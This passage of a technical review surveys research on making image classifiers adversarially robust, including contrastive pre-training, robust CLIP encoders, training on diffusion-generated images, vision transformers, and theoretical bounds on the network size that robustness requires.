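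This sounds contradictory, but the errors cancel out. Suppose an unknown share π of the unlabelled examples is positive. A labelled positive example outscores a random unlabelled one with probability π/2 + (1 − π)AUC, because it has an even chance against another positive. An unlabelled example outscores a labelled negative one with probability πAUC + (1 − π)/2. Adding the two gives

$$\Pr[\text{positive} > \text{unlabelled}] + \Pr[\text{unlabelled} > \text{negative}] = \mathrm{AUC} + \tfrac12$$

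The identity does not contain the unknown share π, so training can raise the AUC by raising the sum on the left. Adversarial training then perturbs all three kinds of example. The identity assumes that the labelled examples are typical of their classes in the unlabelled set. It also applies to only two classes at a time, so a problem like CIFAR-100 would need many comparisons.

### Pre-training before labels are used

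In pre-training, a network learns useful features on one task before fine-tuning adapts it to another. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially pre-trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. This improved robustness, but the pre-training needed far more labels than CIFAR-10 contains, and those labels were for a different set of classes.

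Contrastive learning removes the labels from pre-training. It makes two randomly altered copies of each image, x₁ and x₂, and trains an encoder g, which turns an image into a list of numbers, to minimise

$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x_1),g(x_2))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{x'}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(g(x_1),g(x'))/\tau\big)}$$

The sum covers x₂ and the copies of the other images in the batch, sim is cosine similarity, and τ is a temperature. The loss is low when the two copies of an image have similar encodings and copies of different images have dissimilar ones. RoCL, by Kim and colleagues, is an adversarial version of this method. According to *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (2023), the attack maximises the contrastive loss and training minimises it.

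*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced a related method, ACL. Its main version trains on clean and attacked copies at the same time, with separate batch normalisation for each. The developer then adds an output layer and fine-tunes the network adversarially. With all the CIFAR-10 labels, starting a WRN-34-10 from ACL instead of random weights raised the standard accuracy of TRADES by 0.8 points to 85.1% and its robust accuracy by 1.3 points to 56.7%. A later method, DynACL, starts with strong random alterations and weakens them as pre-training continues. DynACL++ adds a further stage with pseudo-labels.

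Pre-training helps much more when labels are scarce, as Wu and colleagues' AutoAttack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 show:

| Labels | UAT++, no pre-training | ACL | DynACL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 11.3% | 31.0% | 44.3% |
| 90 | 17.9% | 41.9% | 44.5% |
| 450 | 27.2% | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| 4,500 | 46.1% | 47.1% | 48.6% |

SNORD still beat DynACL++ at every one of these label counts, by 0.6 to 5.3 points, without any adversarial pre-training. Starting SNORD from DynACL++ weights added 0.9 points on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the labels, but lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 with 5% of the labels, where over 40% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Good pseudo-labels seem to provide most of the benefit of pre-training, and pre-training does not make up for bad ones.

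Adversarial contrastive pre-training is also slow. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* mentions later work that selects a subset of the images to shorten training. Adversarial contrastive pre-training reduces the need for labels, but it still requires a large supply of suitable images and many passes through them.

A more recent contrastive method trains on labelled and unlabelled images together. Its developers argue that ordinary attacks leave some non-robust features intact, so the network can still rely on their correlation with the label. Their method looks for more complete perturbations that break this correlation and uses the few available labels to guide the contrastive training.

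### Making CLIP encoders robust

CLIP is a widely used pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million captioned pictures. A picture and a text with similar meanings get similar encodings, or embeddings. CLIP can therefore classify a picture without further training. A user writes texts such as "A photo of a cat" and "A photo of a dog", and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. Vision-language models such as LLaVA, which answer questions about pictures, connect CLIP's image encoder to a language model.

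Systems that use CLIP, such as LLaVA, inherit its vulnerability to attack. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed each pixel value in a picture of a busy street by at most 4/255, and LLaVA produced a reply directing the user to a web address.

An earlier defence, TeCoA, fine-tunes the image encoder by adversarial training on labelled ImageNet images, using the text embeddings of the ImageNet classes as outputs. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with it. First, training only on the ImageNet classes can distort the embeddings of other images. Second, the training uses cosine similarity, which ignores an embedding's length, so it may arbitrarily change the length, which language models such as LLaVA's rely on.

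Their own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder in training and φ_org is a frozen copy of the original. The loss trains the new encoder to give an attacked picture the embedding that the original gave the clean one. The frozen copy serves as a pseudo-labeller whose targets are embeddings instead of classes. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity between a picture's embedding and that of any text changes by at most twice the distance between the picture's old and new embeddings, divided by the length of the longer one. If the embeddings of clean pictures stay close to the originals, a developer can put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

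Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet with a ten-step attack and used about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The table shows average scores for LLaVA on two captioning and two question-answering datasets. Captioning scores are not percentages, so the averages are useful only for comparing encoders.

| Image encoder | No attack | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
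| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE's advantage is larger without an attack than with one, which fits its aim of preserving the original embeddings. With OpenFlamingo, another vision-language model, FARE trained at 2/255 scored 11.9 under the 4/255 attack, below TeCoA's 13.3. Even the best encoder lost more than half of its score at 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. However, encoders trained at 4/255 stopped the targeted attacks that made LLaVA produce text chosen by the attacker.

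*LORE* (2025) keeps the label-free approach but treats fine-tuning as a constrained optimisation problem, with a parameter that controls how much clean performance the encoder may lose in exchange for robustness. Other successors reintroduce text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) acknowledges that FARE reduces TeCoA's overfitting to the training classes, but guides fine-tuning with higher-quality text than simple class names. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses richer descriptions to create the adversarial examples, so they do not depend on the exact wording of one prompt.

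Papers also disagree about which data to use for fine-tuning. According to *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), fine-tuning on a classification dataset such as ImageNet departs too far from CLIP's original training, which weakens the encoder and limits how well its robustness carries over to other tasks. The paper proposes following the original training procedure more closely. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) keeps the practical advantage of FARE, which is that the developer fine-tunes the encoder once and then uses it in LLaVA for classification, captioning and question answering.

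All of these methods depend on what CLIP learned from its 400 million captioned pictures. FARE needs no labels for fine-tuning, but CLIP's original training used the captions as supervision. Adversarial training from the start would avoid having to make the encoder robust afterwards, but *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* describes it as computationally intensive.

CLIP can also help train a small robust classifier when labels are scarce. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) compares two models for selecting a tenth of 500,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10. With 1% or 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, selecting images with CLIP gave higher robust accuracy than selecting them with a model the researchers had trained themselves.

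## Generating the extra images

A year after the makers of Tiny Images withdrew it, researchers could get extra images without collecting them from the web. They trained a generative model on the benchmark's own training images and used it to generate a million or more new images as the extra data.

### The procedure

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, describe three steps:

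1. Train a generator and an ordinary classifier on the original training set.
2. Draw images from the generator and let the classifier assign a pseudo-label to each.
3. Train a new network adversarially on batches that mix real and generated images in a fixed proportion.

This method is the same as robust self-training except for the source of the images. Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss and drew all the images before training began.

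Some generators are class-conditional, meaning the developer specifies a class and gets an image from that class. The class serves as the label, so the second step needs no classifier.

### The main recipes

The first large gain came from Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a WRN-70-16 with a million images from DDPM, an early diffusion model, and it reached 64.20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, seven points above the best earlier network without extra data. They later split this work into two conference papers, including the one by Gowal and colleagues.

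Gowal and colleagues increased the number of generated images to 100 million and reached 66.10%, compared with the previous best of 65.87% with collected images. A small ResNet-18 trained on the 100 million images reached 58.50%, which was higher than the result for a WRN-70-16 trained without them.

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) published the same idea within weeks in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*. Their WRN-34-10 reached 60.60%. They also tested perturbations limited by Euclidean length instead of by the change to each pixel value. On that test, the same type of network reached 77.80% with ten million generated images, compared with 73.66% for an earlier one trained without any.

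Two years later, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training pipeline but replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. With 50 million class-conditional images, they reached 70.69%. The table shows the results for WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10. An epoch is 50,000 images in every row, regardless of the size of the generated set.

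| Recipe | Generator | Generated images | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra data | none | 0 | 200 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | DDPM | 1 million | 800 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | 1 million | 400 | 86.94% | 63.58% |
| Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
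| Wang and colleagues | EDM | 5 million | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| Wang and colleagues | EDM | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The recipes also differ in how they mix real and generated images. With a million generated images, Wang and colleagues used 30% real images in each batch, so an epoch had 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images. With larger generated sets, they lowered the real share to 20%. On SVHN, both Rebuffi and colleagues and Gowal and colleagues used 40% real images. Sehwag and colleagues weighted real and generated images separately in the loss and chose the weights by a search.

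To make each set of one million images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter the larger sets.

Training takes far more compute than generation. At the speeds Wang and colleagues report, generating 50 million images takes about 440 A100 GPU-hours, and training the WRN-70-16 on them takes about 2,600.

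The gains on other datasets vary widely. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy with a WRN-70-16 rose from 30.03% without extra data to 34.64% with DDPM images and 42.67% with EDM images. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues added five million generated images to the more than one million real training images. Robust accuracy rose from 44.44% to 45.30% with a large network at half the usual budget, and barely rose with a smaller network.

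For TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller pictures, the result depended heavily on the generator's training data. Wang and colleagues got 21.56% without generated images, 23.40% with an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, and 31.30% with an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. Much of the difference between the last two results probably comes from the additional real photographs used to train the generator, since both classifiers trained for 400 epochs, though with different shares of real images in each batch (40% and 20%). A claim that a method uses "no external data" is therefore accurate only if it holds for the generator as well as the classifier.

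### Measuring the quality of generated images

Researchers usually measure quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). They pass the real and the generated images through Inception, a standard image network, and take the features from one of its last layers. They then compare the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the two sets:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

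The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated. A lower FID is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. A low value requires images that are realistic and varied, but it does not show that they are new. A generator that returned copies of its training images would score close to zero but add no new images to the training set.

Wang and colleagues varied quality by changing the number of steps in which EDM removes noise from a picture. They trained a WRN-28-10 on a million images from each setting:

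| Steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Within each column, a lower FID goes with higher robust accuracy, and twenty steps is best on both measures. This pattern does not always hold between columns. The unconditional images at twenty steps have a lower FID than the class-conditional ones at ten, but the network trained on them is slightly less robust. This may be because the unconditional images needed pseudo-labels, which came from a classifier with 96% accuracy.

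The images generated in five steps are of poor quality, but training on them still raised robust accuracy by about three points over training without generated images.

### Variety

FID is a worse guide when the images come from different kinds of generator. Gowal and colleagues compared DDPM with two generative adversarial networks (BigGAN and StyleGAN2) and a variational autoencoder (VDVAE). They also tried a crude generator, which fits one multivariate Gaussian to the pixel values of each class and produces blurred patches of colour.

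To measure variety, they drew 10,000 images from each generator and used Inception features to find each one's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other generated images. With an ideal generator, each group would supply a third of the neighbours. They also estimated coverage, the share of test images that are the nearest neighbour of at least one generated image. The robust accuracies are for a WRN-28-10, which scored 54.44% without generated images.

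| Generator | FID | Nearest neighbour is another generated image | Coverage of test images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 99.7% | 12.2% | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 75.9% | 33.8% | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 70.2% | 39.1% | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 41.5% | 49.1% | 60.73% |

StyleGAN2 has the lowest FID, but robust accuracy was 2.6 points higher with the DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues found signs that StyleGAN2 had slightly memorised its training set. Coverage ranks the five generators in the same order as robust accuracy. However, the difference between the top two is tiny, and distances in Inception features are only a rough measure.

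Training on generated images alone showed the importance of variety more clearly. A network trained on BigGAN images had a robust accuracy of about 95% on new BigGAN images but 43% on real test images. The BigGAN images were easy to classify and too similar to one another. With DDPM images, the figures were 64% and 58%. Training on only the 50,000 real images that DDPM had learned from gave 54% on real test images, so a million DDPM images were more useful than the originals.

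Conventional data augmentation lacks this variety. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, has an FID of 7.71, better than BigGAN's. But 90% of mixup images have their nearest neighbour in the training set, and earlier work found that mixup did not improve on simple cropping and flipping.

Sehwag and colleagues also report that FID fails to predict which generator will help most. They propose a measure called ARC, for which they train a network (a discriminator) to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both:

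$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \Big(\mathrm{Racc}^*_\varepsilon - \tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Here Racc\* is the accuracy of the best discriminator against an attacker with budget ε. This accuracy falls towards 50% as the budget grows, and it falls sooner if the two sets are close together, so a smaller ARC is better. The attack is essential because without it even a four-layer network could separate every generator's images from real ones almost perfectly. Sehwag and colleagues report that ARC ranks generators correctly, and they attribute the success of diffusion models to their closeness to the real data on this measure. They also use the discriminator to choose individual images, and those that are hard to separate from real ones work better than random ones.

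### Number of images and length of training

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs with different numbers of generated images. Robust accuracy was 54.4% with no generated images, 58.9% with 100,000, 62.8% with 500,000, 63.4% with a million and 64.5% with 50 million. They attribute the levelling-off to the network's limited capacity.

The length of training also limits the gain. Training for 400 epochs with 35,000 generated images per epoch uses at most 14 million of the 50 million images. Going from one million to five million images added 0.7 points in 400 epochs but 1.4 points in 800 epochs with larger batches. With 20 million images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%. Without generated images, longer training lowers robust accuracy, so a large generated set is valuable partly because it makes long training worthwhile.

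Gowal and colleagues' result with 100 million generated images also combines more images with longer training. Their training run processed 100 million images in total, including real ones, so each generated image appeared less than once on average.

### Why samples from the same images help

The generator was trained only on the original training images, so any information its samples contain about airplanes or frogs must come from those images or from the generator's design. Three groups have tried to explain why the samples still help.

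**Coverage.** Gowal and colleagues list conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on the true distribution. For a network of limited capacity, two conditions are enough: the pseudo-labeller is right on every realistic image, and the generator reproduces the true distribution exactly. With unlimited capacity, two weaker conditions can replace the second one:

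- The generator never produces an image that lies within the perturbation budget of a realistic image but gets a different pseudo-label.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

An appendix by Rebuffi and colleagues, under the heading "Randomness is Enough", gave an earlier version of this argument. It says that blurred Gaussian samples can help because they are unlikely to be adversarial examples and have some chance of looking like a real image. In the experiment, these samples raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points at the best mixing ratio, 80% real images. Robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.39 points across ten training runs without generated images, so a gain of this size at a single ratio could partly be luck. But every ratio between 50% and 90% real images gave some improvement.

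Other experiments tested the conditions by violating them. A WRN-28-10 still reached 58.15% robust accuracy when the pseudo-labeller was right 74% of the time, compared with 60.73% when it was right 96% of the time. To test coverage, Gowal and colleagues treated BigGAN images as the real data and trained on a mixture in which 99% of images came from the Gaussian fit. Once the remaining 1% included all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 had robust accuracy 17 percentage points higher than a ResNet-18, which fits the prediction that capacity can make up for a poor generator.

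These conditions are sufficient but do not specify how many samples are needed. Choosing pixels completely at random would also give every realistic image some chance of appearing, but nobody could draw enough samples to see one. The argument also does not explain how a generator trained on 50,000 photographs can cover realistic images that are not among them.

**Closeness.** Sehwag and colleagues measure the robustness of a classifier h by the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h misclassifies. For a classifier trained on generated images, they split this into three parts:

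$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,\text{real}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Rob}(h,\text{training sample}) \;-\; \text{generalisation penalty} \;-\; \text{distribution-shift penalty}$$

The generalisation penalty is the difference in robustness between the sample and new images from the same generator, and the distribution-shift penalty is the difference in robustness between generated and real images. The shift penalty is provably at most the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that images must move to turn the generated distribution of each class into the real one. This is because moving an image by some distance changes its distance to the nearest misclassified point by no more than that amount.

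Adversarial training on 50,000 real images has no distribution shift but a very large generalisation penalty. Training on generated images can shrink that penalty, because more samples can be drawn, but it introduces a penalty from distribution shift. The trade-off is worthwhile if the generator is close enough to the real distribution.

The bound does not explain why a generator trained on so few images should be that close. The Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate from samples. ARC shows only that the distance is at least four times ARC, so a small ARC does not guarantee that robustness will transfer. The theorem also concerns the average distance to an error, which can be large even if many images fail within 8/255.

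*Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2022) comes closest to answering the question in its title, though for linear and logistic regression instead of neural networks. It splits the final model's error into a part caused by wrong pseudo-labels and a part caused by unrealistic generated inputs.

In their models, pseudo-labelled inputs do nothing for ordinary training. The pseudo-labels come from a model fitted to the real data, and fitting a new model to them only recovers the old one. Adversarial training is different because the best robust model also depends on how the inputs are distributed. For linear regression with Gaussian inputs of covariance Σ, it is

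$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I+\lambda_\varepsilon\Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\theta_0$$

where θ₀ is the best ordinary model and λ_ε is positive when there is an attack. Suppose the features are independent and λ_ε is 1. A feature with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with variance 0.25 keeps only 20%, because an attacker can easily swamp it. A learner who knows θ₀ perfectly still needs Σ to find the robust model, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate Σ.

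A generator trained on the same inputs can estimate Σ better than adversarial training does implicitly, if it makes a correct assumption about the data. In one of the paper's examples, features far apart in the ordering are almost uncorrelated. A generator that assumes this ignores most of the random correlations in a small sample, and its generator cost becomes negligible as the number of generated inputs grows. Standard adversarial training has no obvious way to use the same assumption. In this account, the generated inputs add the generator's assumption about the structure of the data.

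A few images from a poor generator can also help by reducing the random error in the model, but too many pull the model towards the wrong distribution. Lowering the weight of the generated data solves this problem, and with the best weight a larger generated set is always better. Xing and colleagues adjust the weight automatically during training. They tested this on airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, with 1,000 labelled images and 2,000 extra ones, half of which showed other classes. Robust accuracy was 76.1% with equal weights, 79.4% with automatic weights and 79.6% with the best fixed weight.

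Their main theorem assumes that the generator is independent of the training data, which isn't true of any of the image recipes. Only their example about correlations drops this assumption. *Adversarial Training in High-Dimensional Regression* (Xing, 2025) extends the analysis to two-layer neural networks. Nobody has yet identified which assumption about photographs would explain why diffusion models are so useful.

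If diffusion models learn useful structure, a classifier might also learn it directly from them, without generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a diffusion model's internal representations are diverse and partially robust, and that training a classifier to align its own representations with them consistently improved adversarial training.

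### Vision transformers

Generated images have also made vision transformers (ViTs) competitive on small datasets. A ViT divides an image into small patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. It has fewer built-in assumptions about images than a WideResNet and overfits easily, so it usually needs a much larger training set.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViTs on the 50 million CIFAR-10 images of Wang and colleagues, with 20% real images in each batch. All the results below use those images and AutoAttack:

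| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 (Wang and colleagues) | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The paper gives the last figure as 74.94% in one place. Either value is above the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues. Theirs was still the highest on RobustBench in April 2026, so the ViT result had not yet been confirmed there.

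The ViT-L/2 leads the WRN-70-16 by 4.3 points, but the architecture accounts for at most about 1.5 of them, which was the gap after 2,000 epochs. The rest comes from training five times as long, and no one trained the WRN-70-16 for that long. The smaller ViT-B/2's result is more striking, because it matched the WRN-70-16 with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. Wu, Song and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the method that turns gradients into parameter updates. But the new optimiser barely changed the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10, so it does not explain the advantage.

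The ViT depends heavily on the generated images. In shorter runs of 1,000 epochs, the ViT-B/2's accuracy against 40-step PGD was 56.9% with real images alone, 73.6% with generated images alone and 73.8% with 90% generated images. Wu, Song and colleagues take the last figure as evidence that ViTs need a larger generated share than the 80% that suits WideResNets. But the ViT reached 73.5% with an 80% share, and a difference of 0.3 points between single runs is too small to show which share is better.

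## Choosing network size and compute

A developer who has enough images still has to decide how large a network to train on them, and for how long. A larger network needs more computation, both to train and to classify each image. Several theoretical arguments suggest that robustness needs larger networks than ordinary accuracy does. In experiments, the benefit of a larger network depends on how much data and computation are available.

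### Capacity experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues started with a small network for the MNIST digits, which had convolutional layers of two and four filters and a further layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled its size. They trained networks of each size on clean images, on images perturbed by a single gradient step, and on images perturbed by PGD.

Very small networks failed under PGD training, although they became accurate under ordinary training. Larger networks learned to resist PGD, and their loss on attacked images kept falling as they grew. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) estimates from the published plot that robust accuracy jumps from roughly 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reaches about 95% at 3 million.

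On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared only a standard ResNet and one with layers ten times as wide, which is too few sizes to show where the benefit ends. Larger networks also did not make up for a weak attack during training. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on single-step perturbations overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) illustrates the need for more complicated decision boundaries with three small networks trained without attacks on an artificial two-class problem. Their boundaries were too simple to be robust, and a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point was much more robust. But the paper argues that a more complicated boundary does not always require a more complex class of classifiers, as measured by VC dimension.

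### Tasks that defeat simple classifiers

People easily recognise slightly altered pictures, so robust classifiers must exist. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) lists three possible reasons why training fails to find them. Robustness may require more data, more computation, or a more complex classifier. The need for a more complex classifier would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training, and Nakkiran constructs two tasks where he proves this need exists.

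The first is like the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, with coordinates of +1 or −1 that match the class 51% of the time. The simple classifiers are linear: they add up weighted coordinates and take the sign. With 100,000 coordinates, the unweighted sum is on average 2,000 to the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is almost never wrong. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ½ can move the sum by 50,000. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and do no harm. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up defeats the attack, as in the earlier model, but makes the classifier nonlinear.

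Linear classifiers also face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in this task. A classifier that uses one coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack, because a change of ½ cannot alter the sign. Adding up three coordinates raises standard accuracy to 51.5% but lowers robust accuracy to 13%, since the attack now fails only when all three match the class. Because the rounding classifier avoids this trade-off, Nakkiran suggests that the trade-off seen in practice may come from the structure of current classifiers rather than from the task.

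In the second task, an input consists of random bits and a small extra number that reveals the label. The label is a function of the bits, and no program can predict it noticeably better than chance without exponential running time. A classifier that reads the extra number is always right when there is no attack, but an attacker can overwrite that number, so a robust classifier has to compute the function from the bits. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, but the argument only requires one that is too hard for networks of the size in use.

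Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use nearly the same construction to argue that the obstacle is a lack of data. Suppose there are 50,000 training examples and the label depends on 22 coordinates, each +1 or −1, through an unknown rule. There are 4.2 million possible combinations, so the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. Once the attacker has erased the faint extra coordinate, the learner can only guess the labels of combinations it has not seen, and robust accuracy stays below 51%. A large enough network could store the whole rule but could not learn it from so few examples. Constructions like these prove that either obstacle is possible, but not which one applies to photographs.

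### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke prove a lower bound on network size for a much broader class of problems. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input that causes it. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input coordinates and p the number of parameters. Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem is:

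$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 \le \sigma^2-\tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, meaning the variation that the inputs cannot explain, and τ is how far the training error falls below it. About n parameters are enough to fit n examples, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order √d. Keeping it constant takes about nd parameters, d times as many. The theorem has three assumptions:

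- The function changes smoothly with its parameters, and no parameter is extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant over most of them. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise, and the function fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow.

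The proof is easiest to follow with random labels of +1 and −1 and a perfect fit:

1. Take one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it can equal +1 often or −1 often, but not both. The rarer value has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels are common in the training set, so the chance that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. If the class contains N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large.
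4. A class with p parameters behaves like a finite one in which log N is roughly p. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

The bound is close to the best possible, because a function that stores all n examples and places a smooth bump on each one needs only n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also apply the rule to real datasets, though they call these estimates highly speculative. They replace d with a smaller effective dimension, because the pixels in an image do not all vary freely. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the rule gives 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks of Mądry and colleagues became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the rule gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the robust networks of the time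 had.

For CIFAR-10, the number of parameters the law requires depends almost entirely on the dimension chosen. Prach and Lampert estimate an effective dimension of about 28 from the distances between neighbouring images, which would require 1.4 million parameters. Using all 3,072 pixel values would require 154 million. The WRN-28-10 has 36 million, which is between the two, so a developer cannot use the law to determine whether that network is too small.

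The theorem has other limits in practice. The size it gives is necessary for robustness, but training a network of that size may not make it robust. The theorem measures changes to the input by Euclidean length, whereas most results on CIFAR-10 use the ℓ∞ limit, and it concerns the fit to the training data rather than accuracy on new images. The bound also does not apply if a developer stops training before the network fits the noise. It does apply to a small network trained to imitate a large one, unless the large one is exponentially large.

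Das, Batra and Srivastava (2024), in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses*, extend the law of robustness from squared error to Bregman divergence losses, a family that, according to *Does Order Matter* (2026), includes common classification losses. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that without the isoperimetry assumption, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for robustness. Whether robustness requires d times more parameters therefore depends on whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry, which nobody has established.

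### Size comparisons on the same data

Robust accuracy rises with network size when training uses the 100 million generated images of Gowal and colleagues. RobustBench lists 58.50% for the small PreActResNet-18, 63.38% for WRN-28-10 and 66.10% for WRN-70-16.

Without extra data, the gain from a larger network looks negligible. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), an earlier paper by Gowal and other colleagues, moving from WRN-34-20 to WRN-70-16 raised robust accuracy only from 56.82% to 57.14%. However, this comparison starts from a much larger network than the other one, which starts from WRN-28-10. A WideResNet's parameter count grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so WRN-70-16 has seven times as many parameters as WRN-28-10 but only about 40% more than WRN-34-20, which has about 190 million.

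The table gives RobustBench figures for pairs of networks from the same paper. *LAS-AT* (2022) is a method that learns how to attack during training.

| Paper | Extra data | Smaller network | WRN-70-16 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | none | WRN-34-20, 56.82% | 57.14% | 0.3 |
| *LAS-AT* | none | WRN-34-10, 56.26% | 57.61% | 1.4 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2020 | collected images | WRN-28-10, 62.76% | 65.87% | 3.1 |
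| Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021 | 1 million generated | WRN-28-10, 60.73% | 64.20% | 3.5 |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 100 million generated | WRN-28-10, 63.38% | 66.10% | 2.7 |

The table has no pair of results comparing WRN-28-10 with WRN-70-16 without extra data. The closest substitute for the missing WRN-28-10 result is the 54.44% that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2021 for that network without generated images. This is 2.7 points below the 2020 result for WRN-70-16, the same gap as with 100 million images. The comparison is only a rough check because the two figures come from different papers. Larger networks clearly help when data is plentiful, but these figures do not prove that they help more than when data is scarce.

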